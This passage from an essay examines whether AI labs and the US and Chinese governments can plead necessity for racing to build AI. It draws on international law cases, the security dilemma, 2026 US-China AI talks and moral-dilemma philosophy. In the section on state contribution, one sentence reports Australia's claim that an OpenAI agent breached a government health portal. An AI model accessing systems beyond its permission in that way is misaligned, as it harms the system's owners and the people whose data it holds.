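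The question matters for the labs because their lesser-evil plea often rests on the threat from authoritarian states, as Amodei's does. American officials make a similar argument on behalf of the country. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

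### Necessity between states

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often treat them as a statement of customary law. Under Article 25, a state may plead necessity for breaching an obligation only if its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community.

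Article 25(2)(b) rules out the plea if the state contributed to the situation. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) adds that the contribution must be substantial, not incidental or peripheral.

In 1967, for example, the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and the British government bombed the wreck to burn its oil. If a British warship had caused the wreck by ramming the tanker, the government could not have pleaded necessity, even though the oil would have threatened the same beaches.

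The articles before it cover two similar pleas.

| Plea | When it applies | Earlier conduct that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Force majeure, Article 23 | An irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to comply | The situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or with other factors, or the state accepted the risk |
| Distress, Article 24 | An official, such as a pilot in a storm, has no other reasonable way to save his life or the lives of people in his care | The situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or with other factors |
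| Necessity, Article 25 | Breaking the obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril | The state contributed substantially to the situation |

A state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, which is easier to show than that the situation was "due" to its conduct, the test for barring force majeure. The commentary lets a state plead force majeure even if it unwittingly helped to cause the impossibility while acting in good faith. The Commission wanted stricter limits on necessity because a state pleading necessity could have complied and chose not to.

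The Model Penal Code does the reverse, making duress easier to lose than the choice of evils defence. Robinson's objection to forfeiture seems to apply here too. Suppose a government neglects a dam and can then save the town below only by flooding a neighbouring country's fields. If its neglect bars it from pleading necessity, it has a reason to let the townspeople drown.

But that reason is weaker for a state than for the man with the faulty muffler, who might go to prison. A state that breaks an obligation mainly has to end the breach and repair the damage, so the government can flood the fields and pay for them. It might owe compensation under Article 27 even if its plea succeeded, as it might under the German rule on self-caused dangers.

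### Hungary and the Danube

Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty in 1977 to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it, pleading that the project endangered drinking water and wildlife. In *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice accepted that the environment could be an essential interest. It rejected the plea because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

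They added that the plea would have failed even if the danger had been real, because Hungary had helped cause it. Hungary had signed the treaty after many scientific studies, so it presumably knew the situation as experts then understood it. In 1983 it asked to slow the work, mostly to save money. In 1989 it asked to speed the work up, then suspended it three months later.

This is a rather weak account of fault. Hungary said the early studies were inadequate, and if that was true, it had signed in good faith on poor information. The judges' point about the changes of pace is stronger, because a government that speeds up a dangerous project has a weak case for pleading the danger soon afterwards.

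In 1992, Czechoslovakia responded by diverting much of the Danube into a canal on its own territory. The judges held that this was also unlawful, because it was out of proportion to Hungary's breach. A rival's wrongdoing therefore doesn't justify every response to it.

### One crisis, two answers

Argentina pegged its peso to the US dollar in 1991. Ten years later its economy collapsed, and the government defaulted on its debts and ended the peg. It also stopped gas companies from calculating their charges in dollars, which it had promised foreign investors they could do. Two American investors, CMS and LG&E, took Argentina to arbitration, and Argentina pleaded necessity in both cases.

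The CMS arbitrators ruled against Argentina in 2005. They found that the crisis had foreign and domestic causes, but government policies since the 1980s had contributed substantially to it. It did not matter that no "particular administration" had made the crisis. They awarded CMS $133.2 million.

In 2006 the LG&E arbitrators accepted that Argentina's plea covered the worst seventeen months of the crisis. They held that LG&E had not proved that Argentina contributed to the crisis, and that the government had shown a desire to slow it by all available means. One arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both tribunals.

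The tribunals reached different results partly because the LG&E tribunal relied mainly on an emergency clause in the investment treaty and used Article 25 as support. They also differed over proof. CMS won on this point even though the crisis had mixed causes, whereas LG&E lost because it had not shown that Argentina had contributed to the crisis.

The CMS finding is more convincing on the facts, because the peg and the borrowing were government policy, and the LG&E tribunal's remark about slowing the crisis doesn't show who caused it. That remark is more relevant to whether a state has since done something to make up for its part, much as withdrawing from a fight is relevant for the person who started it.

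Neither tribunal settled whether a contribution has to be blameworthy. The peg had ended years of ruinous inflation, and many economists once admired it. In 2010 a review committee annulled a similar award to Enron, partly because the arbitrators had adopted an economist's opinion about the causes of the crisis without working out the legal test. The committee thought "contributed" might require only a causal link, or some fault as well.

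That gap resembles the one Robinson found in the Model Penal Code. It matters for arms races because each side can contribute to the race by taking precautions that look sensible at home.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. It works roughly like this:

1. State A fears an attack and arms to defend itself.
2. State B can see A's weapons but not its intentions, so it arms too.
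3. A takes B's weapons as proof that it was right to be afraid, and arms further.

Both states may end up less safe than before, although neither wanted a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that this security dilemma is worst when weapons for defence look the same as weapons for attack and when attacking is easier than defending. AI meets at least the first condition, because a model that finds holes in a country's own software for engineers to repair can find the same holes in someone else's.

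The American "missile gap" shows how a mistaken estimate can make this worse. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about his factories. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won.

By September 1961, US intelligence agencies had used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was ahead, but it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that better information about Soviet plans would have let the United States build a smaller arsenal.

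Kennedy may have sincerely believed in the missile gap. That could reduce his blame, but it would not establish necessity, because the judges in the Danube case held that fearing a possible peril is not enough. Khrushchev would also have had little basis for complaining about the American build-up, since he had helped create that mistaken belief.

### Plans and chips

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It described AI as a new focus of international competition. Another plan, from August 2025, concentrates on spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life.

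In October 2022 the American government restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, saying the technology could help China's armed forces. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opened by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. It also proposed testing frontier models for national-security risks, so speed was not its only aim.

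Each government can describe its own steps as defensive. On 20 November 2026 Bessent said American labs had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese officials see the chip controls as an attempt to hold their country back. At the two governments' AI talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and raised the controls instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

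According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators also argue that more controls will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Bessent's remarks partly support this argument. He said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that China is allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was "probably many years behind".

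That last estimate weakens the race excuse, because if China is many years behind in chips, the United States has time for safety tests and racing is unlikely to be its only way to protect itself. An American official could answer that China can rent or smuggle the chips it can't make. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented overseas data centres could supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

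The controls might even reduce the danger, because a country with a longer lead can slow down more easily. But this works only if the country uses its lead to be careful. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### The talks of 2026

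The two governments have also begun to talk. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI, and that September in Washington they announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

The official accounts differ mainly in wording. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council on a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", both meant for discussing risks and benefits. China's Ministry of Commerce says that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The next session was due by the end of November.

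Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" towards global governance of AI and wants the United Nations to play the central role in that governance. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

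Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The accounts are compatible, but Xi's wording is more general and does not mention weapons.

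Three days before the meeting, the American government had tightened its chip controls again. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres there. The rule exempts American-based companies and took effect on the day the leaders met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the following week it extended a pause on its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and other minerals used in chips and military equipment.

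By early December, the governments had agreed to talk and warn each other, but they had announced no limit on how fast either would build more powerful systems. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations now allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this makes cooperation harder.

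### Has either state contributed enough?

No treaty forbids states from racing to develop AI, so Article 25 mostly applies by analogy. It could apply more directly if an AI system did serious damage abroad, because states must take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other countries. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health portals. One breach by a private company doesn't make the American government responsible. But if a government knowingly let its labs skip tests to beat a rival, and a worse accident followed, it might want to plead necessity.

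Both governments would probably lose under the CMS tribunal's reasoning. Each could point to the other's plans as a cause of the race, but the tribunal rejected Argentina's plea even though outside factors had also contributed to its crisis. Arguing that the race would have happened anyway would not help either government, because a race between two countries needs both of them.

The LG&E tribunal's reasoning is more favorable to these governments, since an accuser would have to prove that a government contributed to the crisis, and the government could cite its efforts to slow the crisis. The talks would count in its favor, but nobody could yet say that it had used all available means. A government that talks while it races has not withdrawn, just as a company has not withdrawn if it calls for a joint slowdown and keeps training.

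The security dilemma is a reason to ask whether a state was at fault, as well as whether it contributed to the race. If each government took only reasonable precautions, both contributed, but perhaps neither is to blame. A government is more clearly at fault if it took a step that it knew would drive its rival to respond, when it had a less threatening way to protect itself. Sharing a method for preventing accidents, for example, threatens nobody. Announcing a race for global dominance was likely to draw a response, though China had announced large ambitions eight years earlier.

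### The duty to protect citizens

A government may reply that it must protect its citizens whatever its predecessors did. This legal argument failed in CMS because a state, like a company, remains the same legal person when its leaders change. It also doesn't suit the present leaders very well, since Xi has been in power since 2012 and the 2017 plan is his own government's, while Trump's administration wrote the 2025 Action Plan.

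It is much stronger as a moral argument. Lab B can close, and its customers will go elsewhere, but a government can't give up defending the country because an earlier one behaved recklessly. Its citizens are like the townspeople in Robinson's forest fire example, who need saving no matter who lit the fire. If Chinese or American hackers use AI to attack power stations, the government under attack should repair its defences even if its own policies hastened the attack.

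That doesn't entitle the government to do anything it calls protection. Repairing a power station endangers almost nobody, but training a more powerful model without proper tests may endanger everyone, including the citizens the government wants to protect. Article 25 would not excuse the training, whoever started the race, if it seriously impaired an essential interest of the international community. Both governments can also make the same argument at the same time. If each endangers the world to protect its own people, both peoples may be worse protected than if neither had done so.

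### Who should pay?

The other reply is that citizens should not suffer for the faults of officials. The CMS award was less than four dollars for each Argentine, but many of them had just lost their jobs or savings, and few had any part in designing the peg. Citizens of a democracy bear some responsibility for their government, though children and people who voted for the losing side bear little or none. Chinese citizens have far less say over who governs them.

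Excusing a state, however, leaves the loss with the people harmed. When the LG&E tribunal excused Argentina from paying for the seventeen months, foreign investors bore the loss, but they had at least chosen to put money into the country. If an American or Chinese AI system shut down a hospital abroad, the patients would not have chosen to take that risk or had a vote on the policy that led to it.

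The reply is therefore a convincing argument against leaving citizens undefended to penalize their government's mistakes, since they could die as a result. It is a much weaker argument against making the state pay compensation, because a treasury can spread the cost over millions of people and many years.

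## What is owed in a dilemma of one's own making?

A person whose own wrongdoing has left him with only bad options should still choose the least bad one, but he then owes something to the people that choice harms. Likewise, an AI lab that was at fault for entering the race may be right to race carefully now and still be obliged to be candid with the public, bear a larger share of the losses from slowing down, support binding limits, and pay compensation.

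Suppose a roofer promises two customers he will mend their roofs by Friday, knowing he has time for only one. One roof covers a garage and the other a child's bedroom, and heavy rain is coming. He should mend the bedroom roof. But the owner of the garage still has a fair complaint, and the roofer can't answer it by saying he made the best choice available that week.

Suppose Lab B's leaders promised the public that they would never release an untested model, and promised investors a new model every six months. When a test runs late, they have to break one of these promises. They created this dilemma themselves if they knew from the start that the promises would probably conflict, but they were only unlucky if they had good reason to think they could keep both.

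### Aquinas and Donagan on wrongdoers

Medieval theologians called a person "perplexed" if he would sin whatever he did. According to Dougherty's *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought*, the commentators on Gratian's *Decretum*, a twelfth-century collection of church law, dismissed such predicaments as illusions caused by foolishness. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas also denied that anyone is perplexed absolutely, but he strictly separated innocent people's predicaments from those that follow from an earlier fault. A wrongdoer can face what Schenk's *Perplexus supposito quodam* (1990) calls conditional perplexity, in which he cannot avoid sin as long as some condition holds.

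One of Aquinas's examples is a man who wants to be admired. He sins whether he does his duty to show off or neglects it. But he is trapped only while he keeps his motive, and he can drop it. Aquinas says the same of a man whose conscience misleads him because he never bothered to learn what he should have known, since he can correct the mistake.

A lab that says it must either race or let a worse company win should therefore ask what keeps it in that position. The cause may be a wish to be first, or a belief about its rivals that nobody at the lab has checked, and the lab could give up either. The roofer has fewer options because he can't unmake his promises, though he could ask the owner of the garage to release him from one.

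The philosopher Alan Donagan used Aquinas's distinction to defend strict moral rules. He held that only wrongdoers face real dilemmas, and that this is no defect in the rules because anyone who had obeyed them would not be in the dilemma. *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (McConnell, 1978) reserves the term "genuine moral dilemma" for people who are not at fault. It quotes Thomas Nagel's explanation of why self-made dilemmas don't disturb us: "one had to do something wrong in the first place to get into it".

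### What should the roofer do now?

Many philosophers deny that there are any real dilemmas, because the idea seems to lead to a contradiction. Applied to the roofer, their argument goes like this:

1. He ought to mend the garage roof.
2. He ought to mend the bedroom roof.
3. He can't mend both.
4. If he ought to do each of two things, he ought to do both.
5. If he ought to do something, he can do it.

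Steps 1, 2 and 4 imply that he ought to mend both roofs. Steps 3 and 5 imply that this is false.

The argument applies however the roofer came to make his promises. Donagan can say that the roofer has only himself to blame, but the contradiction remains, and the roofer still needs to know which promise to keep. Thomas Hill therefore denies that there are genuine dilemmas, even self-made ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, which McConnell also wrote. Hill thinks people have a moral duty to decide rightly from now on, whatever they have done before.

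Hill's view is more useful to the roofer. If he asks a friend for advice and she says he ought to mend both roofs, he has learned nothing. But a lab couldn't use Hill's view to dismiss its past. The broken promise is part of the roofer's present situation, and deciding rightly from now on includes dealing with it.

### Regret and guilt

Ruth Barcan Marcus and Bernard Williams thought that innocent people can face real dilemmas too. In the best-known example, from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. Both will die if she refuses, and she did nothing to create the dilemma.

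Williams avoided the contradiction by rejecting step 4. He held that a person can have two duties without having a duty to do both, and that the one she doesn't act on can remain as a reason for regret. Philosophers use the term "moral residue" for the guilt, regret or duty of repair that remains after someone has taken the best option left to her.

Nair (2015), in *Moral dilemmas*, sets out the argument that guilt shows some moral dilemmas are real. Its premises are that people should feel guilty only if they ought to have acted differently, and that in some hard cases guilt is appropriate whatever they do. It follows that in those cases they fail in a duty whichever option they choose.

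McConnell objects that this assumes what it needs to prove. Guilt involves believing that one has done wrong, whereas regret requires only that something bad has happened. In the encyclopedia entry's example, an army medic has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will bitterly regret the pain she caused, but she has no reason to think she did wrong. Unless somebody shows that Sophie did wrong, her feelings, however terrible, may also be regret.

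This objection doesn't apply to the roofer. He did wrong when he made the second promise, so he should feel guilty about that even if he was right to mend the bedroom roof. People who disagree about Sophie can agree about him. So someone can have a duty to take the lesser evil and still rightly feel guilty for having made it necessary. Robinson and Alexander similarly hold that, in law, a later act can be right even though the earlier one was wrong.

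If a lab's founders were justified in entering the race, they are more like the medic. They can regret the danger their lab creates without being guilty of anything. They might also compare themselves to the politicians in Michael Walzer's work on "dirty hands", who sometimes have to do wrong for the good of the community, for example by making a deal with a dishonest party boss. But unlike politicians, whom voters choose to look after the community, the founders gave themselves that job.

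### Professor Procrastinate

A lab at fault for entering the race might say, "We would race anyway, so we should race well." The lab is then treating its own expected behaviour as a fixed fact. Philosophers called actualists think people should take their own expected failings into account when deciding what to do, while possibilists think people should consider everything they could do.

The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Goldman introduced in 1978. A graduate student who will present a paper to employers asks the professor to comment on it first.

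| What the professor does | What happens to the student |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the comments | He gets a first-rate job |
| Declines, so he asks someone else | He gets a second-rate job |
| Accepts but never writes the comments | He gets no job |

She is able to write the comments, but she won't if she accepts. Actualists say she should decline, because that would turn out better than accepting. Possibilists say she should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to her.

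The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out awkward consequences of both answers. Possibilism gives the professor a duty that will leave the student with nothing if she acts on it. Actualism lets her escape a duty by being lazy. It can even imply that a murderer ought to kill one person today if he would otherwise kill ten tomorrow, although he could refrain from killing anyone on either day.

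In *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), Jackson and Pargetter defended actualism but kept part of the possibilist answer. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they separated the value of an option from the question of which options to compare. On their view, the professor should decline if the choice is between accepting and declining, but she should accept and write the comments if the choice is between complete courses of action.

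She can avoid breaking either duty, even though the two look incompatible. If she accepted and wrote the comments, accepting would no longer lead to disaster, so she would have no duty to decline. But this solution requires Jackson and Pargetter to say that she ought to accept and comment while denying that she ought to accept, which sounds odd.

Possibilists can reach a similar result by treating the duty to decline as conditional. They can say that she ought to accept and comment, but that if she isn't going to comment, she ought to decline.

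### "We would race anyway"

On either view, if a lab ought not to race at all, racing well is only the second-best thing it could do. In the encyclopedia's example, Ben has three buttons in front of him, which would kill one, two and three people respectively, and he can easily leave them all alone. If he is determined to press one of them, he should press the button that kills one person. But he can't justify pressing it by saying that he was always going to press something.

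The lab's slogan is easy to confuse with the claim that its rivals would race anyway, but it is weaker because it is about the lab's own choices. Possibilists can accept the claim about rivals, because a lab doesn't control what its rivals choose. The lesser-evil plea can therefore hold even if possibilism is true.

Goldman later revised her view so that people could not treat what they are freely doing now as a fixed fact. Suppose the professor would accept only because she was already planning to let the student down. She can drop the plan, so she ought to accept and write the comments. A chief executive who says her company will skip the next safety test is in a similar position if the decision is hers. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, so at least short pauses are within a lab's control.

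The prediction that a lab will race is a better reason for someone who can't control what the lab will do. A safety researcher may know that her managers will race whether or not she stays, and she can reasonably plan around that. Douglas Portmore's securitism holds that a person's duties depend on what she can now ensure she will do later. By the same reasoning, founders who expect investors to take control should not count on the lab's future restraint.

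This creates a problem for founders who argued as possibilists when they entered, saying that their lab could be careful, but as actualists once they raced, saying that it was bound to race. The professor would be making the same switch if she accepted because she could write the comments, then excused herself for not writing them because she was never going to.

Founders can answer that they didn't know how their lab would behave. *Probabilism* offers an alternative to both theories that allows for an open future. A simple way to handle uncertainty is to weigh the chances. If the first-rate job is worth 10 to the student, the second-rate job 6 and no job 0, the professor should accept only if she is more than 60 per cent likely to write the comments. Founders likewise needed an honest estimate of the chance that their safety rules would hold under pressure.

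### What an at-fault lab would owe

Applied to AI labs, these philosophers' views are again only an analogy.

Even blameless people can owe something after a hard choice. W. D. Ross thought that someone who breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the person they let down. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong holds that someone facing a moral dilemma has to compensate others or minimise the damage, according to Philosophy Talk's *Moral Dilemmas and Moral Ambiguity* (2005). A lab that entered the race for good reasons would therefore owe the people it harmed at least an explanation and some help. A lab at fault owes more, just as the roofer owes more than he would if his van had broken down.

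Whoever creates a dilemma owes candour to the people it affects. The roofer should ring the owner of the garage on Wednesday, while the owner still has time to find someone else. A lab should disclose what it promised investors, which tests it skipped, and how much it thinks its own launches hurried its rivals. Regulators can't do much with general warnings about competition. The lab's lawyers may fear that detailed admissions will invite lawsuits. That is a reason to make some of them to a regulator in confidence, but it doesn't justify silence.

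If somebody has to bear a loss, it should usually be the person most at fault, as Arneson argues about self-defence. Suppose a joint slowdown would cost three labs $9 billion in total. A lab that recklessly made the race worse should pay more than an equal share of $3 billion. It could do this by funding independent evaluators or giving away its safety research. It needn't fall further behind, which could endanger the public if its rivals are less careful.

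**Binding limits.** Marcus thought that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that dilemmas seldom arise. The roofer, for example, could keep a diary. A lab that has already given way to competition needs something stronger, such as binding limits, and another of the encyclopedia's examples helps to explain why. Apathetic Andy could play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow, but he won't give the money unless he spends tonight reading a philosopher who will persuade him to. Possibilism allows him to play, since he could still give the money, while actualism requires him to read, since otherwise he won't.

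A lab that says it would race anyway is relying on actualist reasoning, so it should accept Andy's duty too. It should look for something that will change what it does later, such as a law with penalties or an outside body that can block a release. The lab can start by asking for such limits in public, but it must also not lobby to weaken them in private.

**Compensation.** The lab should pay for any harm its shortcut does, even if the shortcut was the lesser evil, as under the German rule on self-caused dangers. It should buy insurance or set money aside, because a serious accident could bankrupt it. Founders who grew rich by culpably entering the race should contribute too. But a compensation fund does not justify every risk. Lisa Tessman argues that breaking some moral requirements causes a loss that no benefit can counterbalance, and a disaster that kills many people surely causes such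 a loss.

### Would this penalise the honest labs?

A lab could object that these duties will fall mainly on conscientious companies. If a lab loses money and its lead by admitting its part in the race, others will learn to keep quiet. The public could end up with less information and a less careful company in front.

The objection is right that admissions are a poor measure of fault. The encyclopedia entry on dilemmas describes Bill, a careful driver who feels guilty after killing a boy whose sledge skidded under his car, though he could not have seen the boy coming. A scrupulous founder may similarly confess to more than he did, while a worse one feels no guilt. Outsiders should therefore judge fault from contracts, internal records and the effects of each lab's decisions. A lab that conceals its part owes as much as one that admits it, and has also failed in its duty of candour.

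Regulators can also make it easier for a lab to be honest by reducing the penalty if it comes forward and repairs the damage, much as federal prosecutors already give companies credit for repairs.

The objection is strongest against asking one lab to give up more than its rivals to slow down. If its rivals give up nothing, they may use the advantage to hire its staff and win its customers. An at-fault lab may therefore have good reason to limit what it gives up alone. It has much less reason to oppose binding limits, because these would apply to its rivals whether or not they admit fault.
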